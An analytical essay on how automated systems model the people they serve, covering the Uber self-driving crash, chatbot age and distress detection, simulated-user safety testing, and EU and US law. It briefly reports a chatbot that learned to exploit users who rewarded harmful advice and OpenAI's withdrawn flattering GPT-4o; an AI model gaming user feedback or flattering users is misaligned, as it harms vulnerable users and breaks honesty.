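Keeping information about people out of a system can also be dangerous when the system has to avoid hitting them. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with its own automated driving system, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

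### The pedestrian and the driver

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the end.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
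| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that kind of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. But whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position doesn't show which way something is moving, so each time the software relabelled Herzberg, it lost the evidence that she was crossing the road.

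The designers had also programmed the software to assign pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was about 115 metres away. This may not have decided the outcome, because the software could still predict from a person's speed and direction that they would cross elsewhere, provided it continuously labelled them a pedestrian. It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Even a tracker with no information about people would have shown something moving steadily across the road if it had kept a complete record of her positions.

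The car was 74 metres from the collision point 3.9 seconds before impact. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within the braking limits Uber had set. According to Fortune (2019), Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop. The software delayed braking for another second without warning the driver, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when that would only reduce the force of a crash. The car hit Herzberg at 63 kilometres an hour.

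Uber was relying on the driver to watch the road, with her hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before impact. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. Uber filmed its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking while its own system was driving.

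So the car lacked a usable model of the pedestrian, and the company had a mistaken model of the driver. Keeping a record of Herzberg's earlier positions would have helped with the first problem. Uber dealt with the second by restoring the second crew member, monitoring drivers' attention live and leaving on the factory braking, which doesn't depend on anybody's attention. Either kind of remedy might have saved Herzberg. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

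Arizona did not review companies' plans before they tested self-driving cars on its roads. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application explaining how the developer would manage inattentive drivers. To ask for this, officials need to know that people are bad at supervising machines, but they don't need to predict what any particular pedestrian will do. The city of Tempe also had relevant evidence about pedestrians, because a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath despite signs against crossing there. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on, which discourages people from crossing there without the city having to identify who might try.

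### Guessing a user's age

Chatbot developers increasingly try to find out who is using their systems. OpenAI began predicting ChatGPT users' ages in January 2026, and applies the under-18 protections when it is unsure. Adults mistaken for teenagers can correct the error with a selfie or, in some countries, an identity document. OpenAI describes the prediction as imperfect but gives no error rate. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system classified minors as adults in about 12 per cent of cases. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18.

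Outside tests suggest that the accuracy of the age prediction is not the only problem. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests in which people using adult-registered accounts told ChatGPT they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version. Over a week, the testers sent 982 prompts that contained signs of a young user, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. A real teenager's account might have given other clues, such as when they were online, but a plain statement of age should need little additional evidence.

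In *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in five popular chatbots, where information about the user's age was available to the chatbot but no part of the service acted on it. They ran 1,050 experiments with prompts written to suit different ages, some with a young child's spelling. When a prompt stated the user's age or school year, the chatbots' estimates were 93 to 99 per cent accurate. With only indirect hints, such as a question about a cartoon, accuracy rose from 19 to 42 per cent as the conversation went on. None of the chatbots blocked a child, although their providers' policies barred children under 13 (Google allowed them with a parent's consent). Some insisted that the user was not a child while replying in childish language.

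Errors can also come from the software around a model. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and Casal (2026) tested language models on recordings of children under 13. The models put the speaker above that age in 2.5 to 42.5 per cent of responses. In one case, a software library had encoded the recordings twice without warning, and the model judged children aged five to ten to be in their thirties and forties and invented explanations for its estimates. Measuring the accuracy of the model alone would not have revealed this fault, so Stewart and colleagues argue that developers should test the whole system, from microphone to decision.

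Even a good estimate can be too imprecise for a strict age limit. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Amid legal battles, social media companies are trying harder* that the gaming site Roblox claims its face scans estimate the ages of people between about 5 and 25 to within one or two years. Scans that accurate would easily distinguish an eight-year-old from an adult, but could mistake a 17-year-old for someone 18 or older.

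### Recognising distress

A user's distress is harder to detect because it changes and severe cases are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warns that detecting such rare cases inevitably brings false alarms.

Suppose 1,500 of a million users show such signs, and a detector finds 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It finds 1,485 people at risk but also flags 9,985 others, so only 13 per cent of its warnings are correct. This may be acceptable if a warning only displays a helpline number, but it would be a serious problem if every warning led to a call to the police.

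Anthropic uses a small model of this kind to scan conversations with Claude and display a banner with crisis services. The banner may also appear when a user is writing fiction about suicide. This barely inconveniences the writer, so the detector doesn't need to infer the user's intent.

Some signs of danger make sense only in light of earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that one model writes about earlier signs of danger and ChatGPT can use later. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and restricts them to serious risks. In its tests, the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. An error can affect several later conversations.

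Recognising that someone is distressed also isn't enough to determine the right reply. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

### Testing on simulated people

Developers can't ethically put people in danger to see how a chatbot responds, so they often use simulated users. Anthropic has one model play a user in a worrying scenario, exchanging dozens of messages with the model under test, and another model grade the result. Longer conversations can reveal problems that single messages don't. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86 per cent of longer scenarios, which also included less clear-cut cases.

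Such tests are only as accurate as their simulated users. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model matched people's answers 69 per cent of the time. When they repeated the survey two weeks later, people matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's headline accuracy of 85 per cent. The simulations were less accurate in economic games, where people made decisions that affected others.

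Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, a language model they described in *Nature* in 2025, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating the person, because the model receives all their real choices up to that point. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that when Centaur had to generate behaviour itself, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always choose the same letter. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied on patterns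 in the data rather than understanding the task.

Later work on simulated individuals was also less encouraging. In 19 studies, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) compared people's answers with those of their "digital twins", simulations based on extensive data about each person. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's.

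That lack of variety is especially a problem for safety tests. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to exploit the 2 per cent of users who rewarded harmful advice. A test with simulated users would have missed this if it left out that 2 per cent, even if it represented everyone else perfectly. Simulated users can still show that a system fails, since a chatbot that encourages a simulated addict to take drugs is clearly faulty. But they provide much weaker evidence that a system is safe for everyone, or of how often it will cause harm.

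### What the law assumes about people

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI according to their effect on people. These bans have applied since February 2025, and breaking them can cost a company up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The technique must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Another ban covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, under the same condition about harm.

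The ban on manipulation assumes that people can usually make informed decisions, and that an authority can establish what they would have decided without the manipulative technique. Nobody can directly observe what one person would have decided, but an experiment can show the effect on a group. If 30 per cent of customers buy after an honest sales pitch and 45 per cent after a deceptive one, the deception changed the decisions of at least 15 people in every 100, although the experiment doesn't reveal which ones. An authority can gather this evidence without explaining how the deception works on people's minds. It also has to show significant harm, which requires judging what is good for the people affected.

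The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines limit this ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or the way somebody types. An employer may not use voice analysis to estimate how staff feel, but the ban doesn't cover a system that infers emotions from the content of their messages. It also doesn't cover tiredness, which the Act treats as a physical state, so a system that detects when a test driver is drowsy would be allowed.

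The ban is easier to apply because it covers biometric data and not text, but this distinction matches the risk poorly. What a pupil writes to a school chatbot could reveal far more about their unhappiness than a camera image of their face.

American rules often depend on what a company knows. The federal law on children's privacy applies to services aimed at children under 13 and to those with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's data. Under California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, an operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users of any age who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to crisis services.

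If a company has a duty to users only once it knows certain facts about them, it has a reason not to learn those facts. Figueira and colleagues argue that a provider has actual knowledge of a child's age once the child reveals it in a chat, and note that some state laws treat wilfully disregarding a user's age as equivalent to knowing it.

Meta's settlement with 48 American states in August 2026 avoids this incentive. It sets goals for how often Meta's systems may mistake minors for adults and requires regular outside audits, according to Ortutay. A target for errors gives a company a reason to look for minors it has missed. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) reports that Meta published no accuracy figures when it announced new AI age checks in May. To measure these errors, the auditors will still need a sample of users whose true ages they know.

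### When protection requires inference

A company can avoid exploiting vulnerable people by treating everyone carefully, without identifying who is vulnerable. To give vulnerable people extra protection, however, it must either identify them or extend the protection to everyone.

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are under 18. If it gives everyone the teenage version, it protects all 100 but restricts 900 adults. A detector that misses 12 per cent of minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of adults would leave 12 minors unprotected and restrict 45 adults. It would have to examine the behaviour of all 1,000 people, including adults who would prefer that it didn't. OpenAI has said that its own approach compromises adults' privacy but that the compromise is worth making, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

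Whether a developer should protect everyone or first find out who needs protection depends largely on how much the protection burdens people who don't need it. A helpline number or a reminder to take a break is a very small burden, so a developer can offer it to anyone and infer almost nothing about them. A ban on violent fiction or a reduced service takes more away from adults, so in those cases there is a better argument for finding out who is a minor.

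Developers can also infer less about people. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) describes a detector that first checks whether a conversation calls for an age estimate, and makes one only if it does. Figueira and colleagues discuss letting people prove their age on their own device, which then sends the service only an age range, such as under 13 or over 18. This would protect privacy better than analysing every conversation, but it wouldn't help identify distress, because no document can certify that.

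Limits on how a company uses information about people matter as much as limits on what it infers, because the information that identifies a lonely teenager who needs protection would also help the company keep that teenager online. OpenAI's rule restricting its safety summaries to serious risks is a sensible limit on use, but outsiders would need access to the company's systems to check that it follows the rule.

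### Acting before harm or after it

Public authorities can also govern by feedback, or error control, through incident reports, complaints, recalls and lawsuits. If a hundred users report the same injury, an authority can order a recall before anyone knows why it happens. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o in this way, after it had reached the public.

Feedback can also miss rare harms for a long time. Records for the stretch of road where Herzberg died listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in the previous ten years. If a fault kills one person in every million journeys, a fleet has to make about three million journeys to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one death. With a popular chatbot, both the feedback and the harm come much faster. If it has a billion users, a fault that seriously harms one user in a million each week would harm 1,000 people in the first week.

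Feedback also depends on who complains. An adult whom a chatbot treats as a teenager is likely to notice and object, while a teenager whom it treats as an adult may welcome the mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, for example, reports complaints from adults stuck in the teenage version. The OECD's database of AI incidents has an entry for the same problem, *YouTube's AI Age Verification System Falsely Restricts Adult Users* (2025). A company that adjusted its system until complaints stopped would treat more minors as adults. Measuring that error requires looking for it, for instance by testing accounts, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did.

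Even a clear warning helps only if an authority acts on it. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a single sensor failed and the aircraft's software repeatedly pushed its nose down, killing 189 people. The US aviation authority told airlines about new procedures for pilots but let the 737 MAX keep flying. In March 2019, a second one crashed in Ethiopia after the same software activated wrongly, killing 157 people, and the authority grounded the model three days later. Its first response had relied on pilots following the procedure correctly in an emergency, much as Uber had relied on its driver.

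Anticipation and feedback therefore suit different kinds of harm. Where a mistake can kill and the danger is foreseeable, as with an inattentive test driver, an authority should require protection in advance. Where harm is minor, reversible and easy to notice, the authority can allow a system and correct it later. When a chatbot gradually changes what people want, they may never complain, so authorities need to commission regular studies of users instead of waiting for complaints.

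### The ethical regulator theorem

In *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020), Mick Ashby uses the 737 MAX as a case study for a much more general claim. His "ethical regulator theorem" lists nine things that a regulator, whether a machine or an institution, supposedly needs:

- clear, ranked goals
- truth about the past and present
- a sufficient variety of possible actions
- the ability to predict what each action will do
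- the intelligence to choose between them
- influence over the system it regulates
- clear, ranked ethical rules
- integrity, including resistance to tampering
- transparency, so that others can later prove whether it followed the rules

The first six requisites are meant to make a regulator effective, and all nine together are meant to make it ethical too. The fourth is the good regulator theorem under another name, and Mick Ashby accepts the claim in the title of the 1970 paper as stated.

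His own argument doesn't prove that the nine are necessary and sufficient either. To show that each item is necessary, he asks readers to cover it in a diagram with a thumb and consider whether the system could still work, and he calls the answer "rather obvious". But a footbridge works without predicting anything, so prediction isn't necessary in the regulator itself, although the bridge's designer had to make predictions. Transparency isn't obviously necessary either, because a person can behave well without leaving any evidence of it.

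To support the claim that his list is sufficient, he reports that no system he considered needed anything else. He concedes that one counterexample would refute the claim, and proposes to add any missing item that somebody finds. Because he can always extend the list in this way, the claim is a working hypothesis rather than a theorem.

The list is more useful as a set of questions for a developer or an inspector. In the case of Uber's test car, it would have drawn their attention to the discarded positions (truth), the missing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks (prediction) and the weak supervision of drivers (integrity). But the list defines ethical behaviour as following the laws and rules of a particular society, so a public authority can't use it to decide whom those rules should protect, or how much a company may find out about people in order to protect them.
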